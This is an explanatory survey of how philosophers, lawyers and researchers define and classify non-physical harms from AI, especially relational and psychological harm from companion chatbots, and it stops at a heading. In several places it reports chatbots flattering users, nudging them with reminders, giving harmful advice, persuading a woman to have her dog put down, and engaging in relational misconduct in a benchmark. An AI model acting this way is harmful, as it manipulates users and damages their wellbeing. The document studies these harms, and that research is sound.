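# Categories of harm from AI systems beyond physical and economic loss

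## What it means for an AI system to harm someone

Harm from an AI system is an adverse effect that the system has had on a person, a group or a society. Physical and economic harms are the easiest to recognise, such as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian or a fraudster uses a cloned voice to convince a mother that kidnappers have her daughter. Other effects are neither physical nor financial. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may drift away from friends, or take on beliefs that nobody else has had a chance to dispute. Researchers, lawyers and regulators increasingly count these effects as harms, but they do not agree on which ones qualify or why. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about the concept of harm itself, which philosophers and courts were already debating before chatbots existed.

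Harm is distinct from hazard and risk, though writers on AI safety often conflate the three. A hazard is a source or condition that could lead to harm. A risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A harm has already happened to somebody. If a chatbot flatters its users whatever they tell it, the flattery is a hazard from the day the company releases the product. The risk is the chance that some user will act on bad encouragement, weighted by how bad the result would be. Harm occurs only when a user, or someone near that user, ends up worse off. A test showing that a model flatters people is therefore evidence of a hazard, but further evidence is needed to show harm.

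Harms also differ in whether they are tangible. In *Privacy Harms*, the American legal scholars Citron and Solove (2022) describe harms broadly as "injuries, setbacks, losses, or impairments to well-being". They complain that courts look for bodily injury or lost money even where the real grievance is intangible, such as distress or a company's broken promise about how it would use people's data. In one lawsuit over iPhone apps that collected personal data without consent, the court found the claim of harm sufficient because the transfers drained the phones' batteries and used up storage, although the plaintiffs' real grievance was the data collection. Citron and Solove point out that intangible harms can also be serious, since emotional distress can impede a person's life as much as some physical injuries do.

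In a hypothetical case, a man talks every night for eight months with a companion chatbot, a conversational AI system designed or adopted for sustained social or emotional interaction. Over those months he stops seeing his brother, but he says he is content. He has lost no money and has no diagnosis. If the chatbot has harmed him, the harm is intangible and he does not report it.

### Harm as a setback to interests

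The philosopher Joel Feinberg's essay *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977) uses what was then the orthodox view among legal theorists, that to harm a person is to invade (thwart) one of his interests. A person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Welfare interests are in things that nearly any plan of life requires, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests are a person's own long-range aims, such as raising a family or producing a book. Wanting something does not by itself create an interest in it. A football fan with no bet on the match may badly want his team to win, but if it loses, the loss disappoints him without harming him.

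Health remains good for someone who has stopped caring about it, but an ulterior interest exists only because the person wants the thing. Feinberg accepts that "if our wants were to change, our interests would too". Suppose that closeness to his brother was one of the man's settled aims when he first opened the app. As long as he wanted it, evenings that crowded the brother out set that interest back. By the eighth month he may no longer want it, and then there is no such interest to set back. The uncomfortable result is that an influence would stop counting as harmful if it wore away the want together with the relationship.

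Welfare interests offer one solution, since they do not depend on what a person wants. The fuller list in Feinberg's 1984 book *Harm to Others* includes emotional stability and the capacity to enjoy and maintain friendships. The man has suffered a setback, however content he feels, if eight months have left him less able to maintain any human relationship, but he may have suffered none if he has let one relationship lapse and could take up others tomorrow. We cannot tell which is true just from his report that he is content.

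A more drastic response is to deny that interests depend on wants at all. Feinberg calls this view ideal-regarding, a term he borrows from the political theorist Brian Barry. It holds that a good character and refined sensibilities are in a person's interest whether he wants them or not. One could add close family ties to that list. Feinberg rejects the view. He thinks a man who is cold, greedy and contented is a bad man who is well off, and that calling him harmed only causes confusion. He also holds that morally corrupting an unformed child does the child no direct harm, provided the child can still pursue his own interests effectively. Many people will find this much harder to accept than the same conclusion about an adult.

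Feinberg also holds that only human beings, singly or in groups and organisations, can invade an interest and so harm someone in the usual legal sense. An earthquake or a plague causes harm only in the ordinary sense. On that reading, the chatbot itself harms nobody in law, though the company that built it might. If the brother had a lasting stake in the relationship, its end can set back an interest of his own even if the man has lost nothing.

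### The counterfactual account and its baseline problem

Feinberg's later test for a setback compares the present state of an interest with the state it would have been in without the invasion. Many philosophers define harm entirely by that comparison. In the standard formulation that Carlson (2018) gives, an event or action is harmful to someone overall exactly when her life as a whole would have gone better without it. In *Harm*, Hanna puts this in terms of possible worlds, asking whether the person is better off in the closest world in which the event does not happen. The definition is appealing because it needs no list of approved interests, treats a lost arm and a lost friendship the same way, and measures each harm by the gap between the two lives.

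Applying it to the man requires knowing how his life would have gone without the chatbot. If he would have kept up with his brother, and that life would have been better for him, the chatbot harmed him. If the two would have quarrelled anyway and he would have spent his evenings alone, the chatbot may have done him good. His contentment does not settle whether he was harmed, because he might have been more content without the chatbot. Judging which life is better also requires a theory of well-being. Someone who thinks well-being consists in feeling good will take his contentment as strong evidence that he is fine, while someone who counts close relationships as good in themselves will not.

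The choice of comparison is known as the baseline problem. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss it as a practical obstacle to measuring harmful influence. Under the simplest baseline, the person's initial state, any significant change counts as harm, even though people change without being manipulated and many changes are good. A news recommender that updates a reader's beliefs, for example, may be keeping her informed. If the baseline were the man's state at month zero, teaching him to cook would count as harm by the chatbot. Even careful writers switch between baselines. Citron and Solove say that harms leave people worse off than before, but they support this by citing Feinberg, whose test compares people with how they would otherwise have been.

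Carroll and colleagues describe two fixes. Researchers can try to estimate "natural shifts", the changes people would have gone through without a recommender, and measure the system's effect against them. Or designers can specify how a person's "delicate state", such as beliefs and moods, would naturally develop, and build the system so that it has no incentive to change that state. Both fixes still require someone to estimate or choose the baseline. It is not obvious how the man would spend his evenings without this chatbot, or whether he would have other chatbots to use.

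That last doubt leads to an objection philosophers call preemption. Suppose the man would otherwise have downloaded a rival's equally absorbing app in the same week. He would then have been no better off without this chatbot, so by the formula it did not harm him, even though it was the app that took up his evenings. Omissions cause the opposite problem. Suppose the brother could have visited in the third month and drawn him out of it, but did not. The man is worse off than he would have been with the visit, so the formula counts the brother's failure to visit as a harm.

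Hanna defends the account against both objections. De Villiers-Botha, in a paper also titled *Harm* (2018), replies that the defence fails and that the account cannot stay neutral about what well-being is. Daniel Immerman proposes a different baseline, on which an agent harms someone by leaving them worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that this proposal fails when an agent performs several actions at once. A company that runs a chatbot nearly always does several things at once, such as generating replies, storing memories and sending reminders, so Immerman's baseline seems unlikely to solve the account's problems here.

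Deciding which event to take away is also difficult. Without any single night's conversation, the man would probably have ended up where he is now, so no single night harmed him. But he might be a good deal better off if none of the conversations over those eight months had happened. This kind of harm builds up over many interactions, none of which need be harmful alone. An evaluator who grades one reply at a time could therefore pass every reply and miss the harm.

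Some critics think the trouble extends beyond awkward cases. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are chancy, it may be indeterminate whether an event was harmful. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, makes a stronger claim. According to the abstract of his paper in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would otherwise have been better off nor true that he would not. If that is right, there may be no fact about how the man's eight months would otherwise have gone. Researchers can still give a chatbot to some people, withhold it from others, and compare the averages. Such a trial is useful for regulating the product because it shows how the product tends to affect people like him, but it does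 not establish how the product affected him.

### The legal list

Lawyers have mostly started from kinds of injury that courts already accept in some setting and argued that courts should recognize them consistently. An influential example is Citron and Solove's typology of privacy harms. Solove recalled on his blog that readers found an earlier draft unwieldy because it had so many overlapping categories, so he and Citron regrouped them under seven headings. Five of the seven cover harms that are neither physical nor economic. In May 2023 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, applied the typology to generative AI in its report *Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald et al., 2023).

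| Type of harm | What it covers | The man |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bodily injury or death | None |
| Economic | Lost money, or a fall in the value of something | None |
| Reputational | Injury to a person's standing in the community | No sign of any |
| Psychological | Emotional distress, or disturbance of peace of mind | He reports none |
| Autonomy | Restricting, undermining or unduly influencing choices | Possible, depending on how the chatbot kept him talking |
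| Discrimination | Entrenching inequality between groups | No sign of any |
| Relationship | Damage to personal or professional relationships | Possible: he no longer sees his brother |

Citron and Solove's autonomy harms include coercion, manipulation, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control over one's data, and chilling effects, in which people hold back from lawful activities. The man's case would most likely be manipulation or failure to inform, if it is an autonomy harm at all. The answer depends on whether the chatbot appealed to his judgement or bypassed it. Citron and Solove concede that the line between acceptable persuasion and manipulation is contestable.

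The relationship heading seems to fit better, but its original meaning is narrow. Citron and Solove were writing about privacy, and they meant a loss of confidentiality and the damage to trust that follows. They give the example of people who meet through a fertility-tracking app and confide in one another about miscarriages. Nobody leaked anything between the man and his brother. Fergusson and colleagues broadened the definition to cover damage to personal or professional relationships that worsens a person's health, well-being or functioning in society. The man's case clearly meets the first half of that definition. Whether it meets the second half depends on whether he is worse off, and Feinberg and the counterfactual theorists disagreed about how to answer that question. A court or a designer can use a list of categories to see where to look for harm, but someone still has to decide what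 counts as a loss.

The list is also open to additions. Fergusson and colleagues added two types of harm from the work of the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini: loss of opportunity, and social stigmatisation and other injuries to dignity. In EPIC's sequel, Schroeder and Villegas Bravo (2024) largely kept the typology but identified some harms outside it. People who described their own privacy experiences for *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) reported harms that Citron and Solove had left out, including a loss of psychological safety.

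### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) divides harms from AI into individual, collective and societal harms, according to whose interest they set back. Drawing on Feinberg, she defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and she counts the breach of a right as one. If a facial recognition system works worse for people of colour and this leads to wrongful discrimination against one of them, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across everyone in the group whom the system affects. Societal harm is a setback to an interest of society at large. In this example, everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including people the system never scans.

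The same distinction applies to companion chatbots. If many users lose a family tie as the man did, and if those losses are harms, together they are a collective harm. Societal harm is harder to establish, because one would have to name an interest that non-users share, perhaps in living among people who keep up ties with one another, and show that the chatbots set it back. Smuha's own examples concern equality, democracy and the rule of law, where the shared interest is more familiar. Sweden's National Board of Trade has since raised a similar concern about gradual effects. Its *Collective Societal Risks* (Kommerskollegium, 2026) argues that EU rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and leave out the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society.

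Smuha also explains why individual complaints are a poor way to detect such effects. People often cannot tell what an AI system has done to them, let alone prove that it was the cause, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. If they can tell, the harm may look too small to be worth the expense of a challenge, which is the threshold problem. And a person may consent to the practice for personal gain, which she calls the egocentrism problem. The man could illustrate all three, since he sees no harm, has no loss large enough to sue over, and likes the arrangement. His brother may object, but Smuha notes that often only the person whose right is at stake can invoke it.

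## How researchers derive categories of harm

Citron and Solove built their list from injuries that courts already accept. Researchers who study AI systems usually start instead from published papers, working group discussions, news reports, or the accounts of people who use the systems. They sort the harms they find into a harm taxonomy, which is an ordered set of defined categories. The categories depend partly on the material the researchers choose, because a harm that never appears in that material cannot become a category.

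### Literature review

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) set out to map every kind of harm that computing researchers had described. They searched a large index of computing literature for eight phrases, including "algorithmic harm", "data harm", "allocative harm" and "representational harm", and found 85 papers. They found another 125 sources by following up citations and searching the publications of advocacy groups and professional bodies. They dropped 38 sources that were off topic or unavailable in full, which left 172.

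Two researchers then read the sources and gave each new kind of harm a short label, called a code. They stopped looking for sources at saturation, the point where extra papers yield no new themes. This is a reasonable stopping rule, but it can't reveal harms that nobody has written about. Shelby and colleagues finished this stage in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and most of their examples concern search engines, recommenders, image classifiers and voice assistants.

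Next they had to group the codes. They merged near-duplicates such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and where one term dominated a cluster, judging by how often authors cited it, they used it as the heading. Three headings were already standard in research on machine learning, and the team deliberately anchored its taxonomy to them:

- Representational harms are portrayals of social groups that reinforce unjust hierarchies.
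- Allocative harms are unfair distributions of resources and opportunities.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups than for others.

Two of these three terms had also been search phrases, so the search itself favoured papers that already used them.

The effect of anchoring is visible in the code counts. The three established headings cover 35 codes in total, while the two that emerged only during the sorting, interpersonal harms and societal harms, cover 66 and 68. The field had a much more detailed vocabulary for discrimination than for what happens between people, and Shelby and colleagues divide representational harms into six sub-types based on 14 codes, but interpersonal harms into only four based on 66.

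Shelby and colleagues define interpersonal harms as those that occur when "algorithmic systems adversely shape relations between people or communities". The four sub-types are loss of agency or control, technology-facilitated violence such as stalking, diminished health and well-being, and privacy violations. Despite the name, an interpersonal harm need not involve a second person, since the category also covers a diminished sense of self. For example, a photo app showed a worker a picture of her dead mother, which left her distracted for the rest of the day. The category is wider than relational harm, which is damage done within or through a relationship, or to a person's ability to form and keep relationships. Yet no sub-type covers the loss of a relationship. If the chatbot drove the man and his brother apart, his case fits the definition but none of the sub-types.

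A review like this covers a wide range of harms and gives researchers a shared vocabulary. It can include slow, society-wide harms, because scholars write about those even when no single event reveals them. But the number of papers about a harm does not measure how often it occurs. Shelby and colleagues add that their sources were mostly academic and reflected mainly Eurocentric views, and that a tidy list can discourage its users from imagining harms that are not on it.

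### Collaborative drafting

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents categories intended for the general public to use. From June 2023, a group of more than 25 volunteers, including journalists, lawyers and computer scientists, met at least once a fortnight to develop them and decided by rough consensus. The group worked with the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of more than 1,500 incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. They asked roughly 50 of the repository's users what they needed, compared existing taxonomies, consulted human rights charters, and sent a draft to outside experts.

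Then they tested the draft on real cases. Over nine rounds between February and April 2024, members of the group produced more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. For each incident, their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 means coders agree perfectly and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Where annotators disagreed, the group revised the definitions and tried again.

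The result has nine harm types, with 69 specific harms beneath them:

- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

The psychological type includes harms that matter for chatbots, such as addiction, isolation, over-reliance, and coercion or manipulation. Annotators also mark each harm as "actual" or "potential". They may call a harm actual only if the public sources state that it happened, which separates harms from risks more carefully than most schemes do. The group is less careful in defining harm as damage to "third-parties", since addiction plainly harms the user.

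Testing on cases exposes vague definitions that a literature review could miss. But the people who wrote the definitions also did the annotating. If their agreement improved from round to round, the definitions may have become clearer, or the annotators may have learned each other's habits. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested the taxonomy on anyone outside the group.

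The autonomy type covers the loss of a person's ability to make informed decisions, as most people would expect, but it also covers identity theft, lost copyright, and lost control over the commercial use of one's name or face. These can all be described as losses of control, but a deepfake of a chief executive has little else in common with a chatbot that wears down someone's judgement.

### Incident analysis

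Incident analysis starts from reported events. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) selected the 499 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository and the similar AI Incident Database in which generative AI was at fault. Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. For each incident they recorded up to two harmed parties, up to two harms, and every "failure mode" that contributed, such as malicious use or a model's invention of false facts. They started with a list of harms that merged Abercrombie's taxonomy with an earlier one by Weidinger and colleagues, and ended with 41 harms in 12 categories.

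Li and Bickersteth's slide presentation of the same work, *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, gives the count for each harm. Financial or earnings loss appears 52 times, emotional distress five times, and coercion or manipulation four times. Loss of autonomy or agency, over-reliance, and addiction each appear once.

The category totals alone give a very different impression. Autonomy is the largest category, with 178 entries, but 108 of those are impersonation or identity theft, 69 are losses of copyright or similar rights, and only one is a loss of agency. The grouping came from Abercrombie's taxonomy. The psychological category has 69 entries, and 46 of them are sexualisation, a code that largely reflects pornographic deepfakes.

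Distress, manipulation and lost agency may be underreported rather than rare. Before a harm is counted, someone must notice it and connect it with an AI system, a journalist or member of the public must think it worth reporting, and a database must accept it as an incident. If the incident involved more than two harms, the coders must also rank this one among the two most severe. Financial loss meets these conditions easily, since it usually comes with a date, a sum and an angry victim. The harm to the man with the companion chatbot fails the first condition because he hasn't noticed anything wrong, which is the knowledge gap that Smuha describes.

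The databases' definitions exclude more harms, because both treat an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition calls for a "sudden" one. Li and colleagues say that harms which accumulate over time are therefore unlikely to appear in their data, and they name psychological addiction and isolation among those that may fall mainly on users. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes a broader definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which allows for a "series of events". Eight months of conversations could count as a series, but the series must still lead to a harm on the OECD's list, such as an injury to health or a violation of human rights, and the man has not clearly suffered either.

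The coding rules also affected the counts, raising some and lowering others. When reports did not establish whether anyone was harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible outcome, which increased the number of harms. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded the case as though her decision had been a mistake. The count for manipulation is low partly because political manipulation or interference has its own code, which appears 95 times.

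The small counts therefore show only that the press reports in these databases seldom described generative AI as causing distress, lost agency or non-political manipulation. The counts are very weak evidence that such harms are rare, and no evidence that they are common.

The number of incidents counted under each type of harm depends on how researchers define the categories. In a later study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving people under 18. They gave each incident one code for harm to an individual and one for harm to a wider population. The individual harm was psychological in 409 incidents, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use, 69 of self-harm and 36 of emotional distress. That total excludes sexualised images, which they put in a separate category for representation and dignity.

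This is not a measured increase since 2025, because Jiao and colleagues studied only minors and included older kinds of AI, such as the recommendation algorithms of video apps. They also took 1,143 of their incidents from the OECD's incident monitor, which Li and colleagues had left out because software rather than people curates it. Even so, with different sources and finer codes, psychological harm went from a category dominated by deepfakes to nearly a third of all incidents. Jiao and colleagues think their figures still under-count dependency and subtle persuasion, which build up in private and seldom produce a reportable incident.

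A framework can also lack a category for some harms. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an influential framework for classifying AI incidents in 2023. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the framework separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harms that have occurred from those that may occur. Its categories include physical health or safety, financial loss and human rights violations. Abercrombie and colleagues compared it with other taxonomies and found that it had no category for psychological harm or autonomy.

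Researchers at MIT built on CSET's categories for the *AI Incident Tracker*, a tool that rates the severity of each case in the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical paper that uses the tool's data, lists the ten original types: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. None of these covers harm to a person's beliefs or feelings. The tool's current version adds three more: psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which usually means damage to what people know or to their ability to form sound beliefs.

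The additions cover harms of these kinds only when someone reports them. A language model produces the tracker's ratings by reading the reports of one incident at a time and rating each type of harm from "negligible" to "catastrophic". MIT notes that this method misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. For the same reason, it would miss a slight loss of human company spread across millions of chatbot users. The "negligible" rating is also ambiguous, because it covers both trivial harm and no reported harm.

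### Users' own accounts

A more direct approach is to ask people what happened to them. For *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2025), Chandra, Naik and colleagues surveyed 283 people in the summer of 2024. Participants were adults living in the United States who had used a conversational AI, had suffered a negative psychological effect from it, and identified as having lived experience of mental health problems. Each could describe up to three episodes. After discarding a few unusable answers, the researchers analysed 290 episodes, about 70% of which involved ChatGPT.

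Two researchers labelled roughly a quarter of the responses to get a first set of categories. Four members of the team then merged and split these categories to fit the examples until the whole team agreed. The team later checked the taxonomy in three workshops with seven advisory board members who had experience of mental health problems.

The result is distinctive because it has three separate lists. The first contains 19 AI behaviours, such as excessive agreement, emotional insensitivity and refusing to help. The second contains 21 psychological impacts, including attachment to the AI, social withdrawal, loss of agency and friction in human relationships. The third contains 15 features of the user's context, such as a lack of social connections, a mental health condition, or the use of a chatbot for companionship.

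Chandra and colleagues use short stories composed from the survey responses to explain why three lists are needed. In two of the stories, a chatbot gives harmful advice to someone who is already upset. John comes to doubt that the chatbot is reliable. A chatbot tells Leah, who is struggling with her body image, to "regain discipline", and she comes to physical harm. The same behaviour leads to different impacts because the users' circumstances differ. Different behaviours can also lead to the same impact. One chatbot refuses to help Jane and another persuades Raj to distrust his own sense of reality, and both users feel they have lost their individuality.

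This method reveals experiences that a journalist would be unlikely to hear about. One participant said that using AI had strained relations with family members, who saw the participant as weak-willed or too emotional. Another had come to prefer AI companionship to human relationships. The effects interfered with daily activities in about half of the episodes and continued for up to a year or more in 7.6%.

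These percentages don't measure how common such harm is among users in general, because everyone in the survey had already reported a bad experience. The man would not have qualified, since he thinks his evenings with the chatbot are going well, and his brother could not have taken part on his behalf. Participants also judged for themselves what had caused their distress, which is difficult for anyone who was already anxious or lonely before using the app.

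Some items on the list of impacts are also not clearly harms. For example, John loses trust in the chatbot after it advises him badly. This may be unpleasant, but he is not obviously worse off for doubting a source of bad advice.

To estimate how often a harm occurs, researchers need a sample of users chosen regardless of whether they were harmed. Literature reviews count papers, incident studies count reports, and participants in Chandra's survey were recruited because they had been affected, so none of these provides such a sample. Researchers who code logs of real conversations don't have to rely on what was newsworthy or what users remember, but the logs don't show what happened to the users' friendships.

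### Causes, events and outcomes

The man's case ends up somewhere different under each scheme.

| Scheme | Where the man's case would go | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Interpersonal harm | No sub-type covers a lost family tie |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Psychological, perhaps addiction or isolation, marked "potential" | No source states that he has been harmed |
| CSET's framework | Intangible harm at most | No observable injury, and no psychological category |
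| Li and colleagues | Nowhere; if somebody reported it, perhaps addiction or over-reliance | No single event to report |
| MIT | Nowhere; if somebody reported it, psychological harm, probably "negligible" | The harm lies in months of use, not in one incident |
| Chandra and colleagues | Social withdrawal and a preference for AI over people, in the context of companionship | He reports no negative effect |

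Some of these differences come from the methods, but others arise because the schemes classify different things. Suppose the chatbot flattered the man and sent him a reminder whenever he stayed away. The flattery and reminders are causes, the nightly conversations are events, and the lost contact with his brother and any decline in his ability to keep up friendships are outcomes. Under Abercrombie's psychological heading, coders who agree on every fact of the case could choose manipulation if they look at the reminders, addiction if they look at the man's habit, or isolation if they look at his social life. The definitions also overlap, since the one for coercion or manipulation lists addiction among its possible results.

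Abercrombie and colleagues let annotators choose as many harms as they like, but a single course of events can then enter the data as three harms. Schemes that limit the number of harms can leave some out, so their counts depend on which part of the story the coder records.

Jiao and colleagues discuss the death by suicide of a 14-year-old boy after a months-long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented personas. They code the individual harm as physical because the outcome was a death, and they record what came before it under failure modes, as overreliance or misleadingly human-like design. This rule is defensible, but anyone who uses their data to count psychological harms will miss one of the best-known cases of psychological harm from a chatbot.

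The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Jiao and colleagues illustrate psychological harm with an Amazon Alexa speaker that suggested a child touch a live electrical outlet, and physical harm with a nearly identical case, a toy that tells a child to do something dangerous, such as touching electrical components. If no child is injured, there is no physical outcome to record, so the coder has to classify the event by either the danger or the presumed effect on the child's mind.

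Sidhu and colleagues observe that some taxonomies classify why an incident happened while others classify what harm it did, and they think a database can usefully keep both. Similarly, CSET's 2023 framework covers harms, while CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* distinguishes six ways that using AI leads to them. Several taxonomies can coexist if each classifies one kind of thing, but mixing different kinds in a single list causes confusion. Chandra's three lists and Li's separate column for failure modes remove much of this confusion, though Li's list of harms still includes coercion and impersonation, which are things someone does to a victim rather than ways the victim ends up worse off.

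### Whether independent coders agree

If categories overlap this much, two people working separately should often classify the same incident differently. Many teams settle disagreements by discussion, which produces a clean dataset but can hide how often the coders disagreed. Jiao and colleagues had two team members independently code a random sample of 150 incidents, then measured their agreement before any discussion.

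Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between coders and corrects for chance, was 0.73 for the categories of harm and 0.67 for the failure modes. By convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Coders agreed even less on whether to flag a case for its plausible worst outcome, with a score of 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. This suggests that coders can identify the broad type of harm moderately well from a news report, but have more trouble saying what caused it or how bad it might have been.

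The agreement score of 0.73 applies to eleven broad categories. The distinctions that matter most for chatbots, such as whether a teenager is dependent or merely distressed, are between subcategories, where agreement could easily be lower. Both coders also belonged to the team that wrote the codebook.

Coders disagree on simpler tasks too. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people judged only whether an incident matched a specific monitoring question. Four people scored a question about AI chatbots, with a kappa of 0.68. Part of the difficulty comes from the reports rather than the categories. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) found that uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable in this kind of work.

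Language models now do some of the classification, and researchers check them in different ways. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), researchers had a model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This catches inconsistent answers, but not a mistake the model makes every time. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), researchers compared eight models' labels with labels that human experts had agreed on. MIT reports that its classifier matches the expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts match each other, which makes it a fair substitute for one more expert, but only as reliable as experts are. For ordered scales such as severity, the team used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, so the score can be good even if the model and the experts often differ by one level.

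A harder test would use coders who did not help write the definitions. Abercrombie and colleagues plan to open their annotation tool to the public, which would show whether people outside the project can distinguish addiction from over-reliance when they read the same report.

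## Relational harm within a person's relationship with an AI

Most of the schemes in the previous section had no category that fit the loss of a family relationship well. Relational harm covers such losses. It is damage done within or through a relationship, or to a person's ability to form and keep relationships. The relationship may be between the user and the chatbot or between the user and another person.

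*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates harm to particular relationships from harm to relational capacities, a distinction it takes from Sarah Clark Miller's work on the psychological abuse of children. The man with the companion chatbot has lost a particular relationship, and perhaps some relational capacity as well. Either loss can happen without the other. For example, a teenager who talks mostly to an app may not lose any friends but may still never learn how to maintain a friendship.

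Damage to a person's capacity for relationships could be the worse of the two, since it would affect every later relationship, but there is little evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes. One is abuse by the chatbot, such as insults or attempts at control, which they expect to impair social development because abuse by people does. The other is constant agreement, which may leave users out of practice at listening and resolving conflicts. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that human relationships involve friction and repair, and that someone used to a companion without friction may find people increasingly hard to bear. *Algorithmic Harm in Human-AI Relationships* (Lima and Belk, 2025) reaches much the same view through psychoanalytic theory. These accounts are plausible, but none of the researchers measured users' social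 skills before and after months with a chatbot.

Psychological harm is a change for the worse in a person's own mind, such as distress or anxiety. It often accompanies relational harm but need not, since the man is content even though his brother is still gone. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines relational harm differently, as any adverse outcome meaningfully linked to the user's interaction or relationship with the AI. Under this definition, if a user tells a chatbot that losing her job has made her miserable, her misery is not relational harm unless the chatbot's reply makes it worse, because it came from losing the job.

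This wider definition includes much psychological harm. Nguyen and colleagues list 35 kinds of relational harm at three levels: the individual, the relationship between two parties, and the wider social network. In 114 conversations between users and AI companions, they recorded 117 instances of harm. Of these, 83 were at the individual level, mostly anger, sadness and other negative emotions. They recorded displacement and divorce once each. Readers therefore need to know whether a figure for "relational harm" counts damaged relationships or bad feelings that arose within a relationship.

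Relational harm depends on who is talking to whom, whereas an insult or a racist joke is offensive because of what the words mean, whoever says them. Zhang and colleagues report an exchange in which a user told a companion that their daughter was being bullied, and it replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. No filter for offensive language would stop that reply, but it angered the user because a companion is supposed to care.

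*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as companions to simulated users and measured how often each behaved badly. The safest, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in 3.8% of conversations overall, but in 27% of those that tested for "infidelity". Two widely used safety filters, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, failed to identify any of the relational misconduct correctly, even when the researchers supplied definitions.

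### Whether a one-sided relationship is harmful in itself

Harm needs only one victim, so a user can have an interest at stake, in Feinberg's sense, when an AI companion turns cruel or disappears. It can seem odd to say that the relationship has been damaged, as opposed to the user's mood or plans, because friendships and marriages normally involve two people who can both be hurt, and a chatbot may have no stake in how things turn out. But the user's interest does not depend on what is happening inside the software.

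Ifländer and colleagues make the stronger claim that the asymmetry is itself a source of harm. Developers make these systems responsive, consistent and emotionally attuned, which reliably invites people to invest emotionally. Users bring genuine needs to the relationship, but the system, they argue, has no stake in it, no continuity of experience and no vulnerability. Users therefore bear the whole burden of the relationship and become attached to something that cannot return the attachment. Because they consider this asymmetry inherent in emotional interaction with AI, their argument applies to happy users as much as to unhappy ones.

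Some of these harms are easy to recognise. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research on users of Replika, a popular companion app, who felt that their companion had needs and emotions they had to attend to. Someone who stays up late to comfort a chatbot loses sleep, even though the chatbot quite possibly can't feel comforted.

One objection is that people benefit from many other one-sided attachments, such as love for a character in a novel or a singer they will never meet. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites research showing that these bonds, which psychologists call parasocial, can meet a need to belong, but warns that they may displace human relationships. There is also some evidence that people benefit from chatbots. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness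 under some conditions, and others that link heavier use to greater loneliness. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, identified a group of 200 openly affectionate and positive posts, about 6% of its sample.

Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that people who relate to AI in this way often understand what it is, and that for some of them the alternative is having no one to talk to, not human company. If such a person is less lonely with the chatbot than without it, it is hard to say how the asymmetry has harmed them.

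Asymmetry in a relationship with an AI companion is better described as a hazard than as a harm. It means that the user will bear the whole loss if something goes wrong, but it does not show that anything has. A reader's attachment to a novel is just as one-sided. There are good reasons to worry more about companions, since a companion responds to its user, adapts to him and asks for things, and a company earns money from the attachment. But these reasons concern responsiveness and commercial control, not asymmetry. The argument from asymmetry is more convincing for someone who wants to be loved in return and believes that he is, since he may have stopped looking for love anywhere else.

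### What Replika users posted

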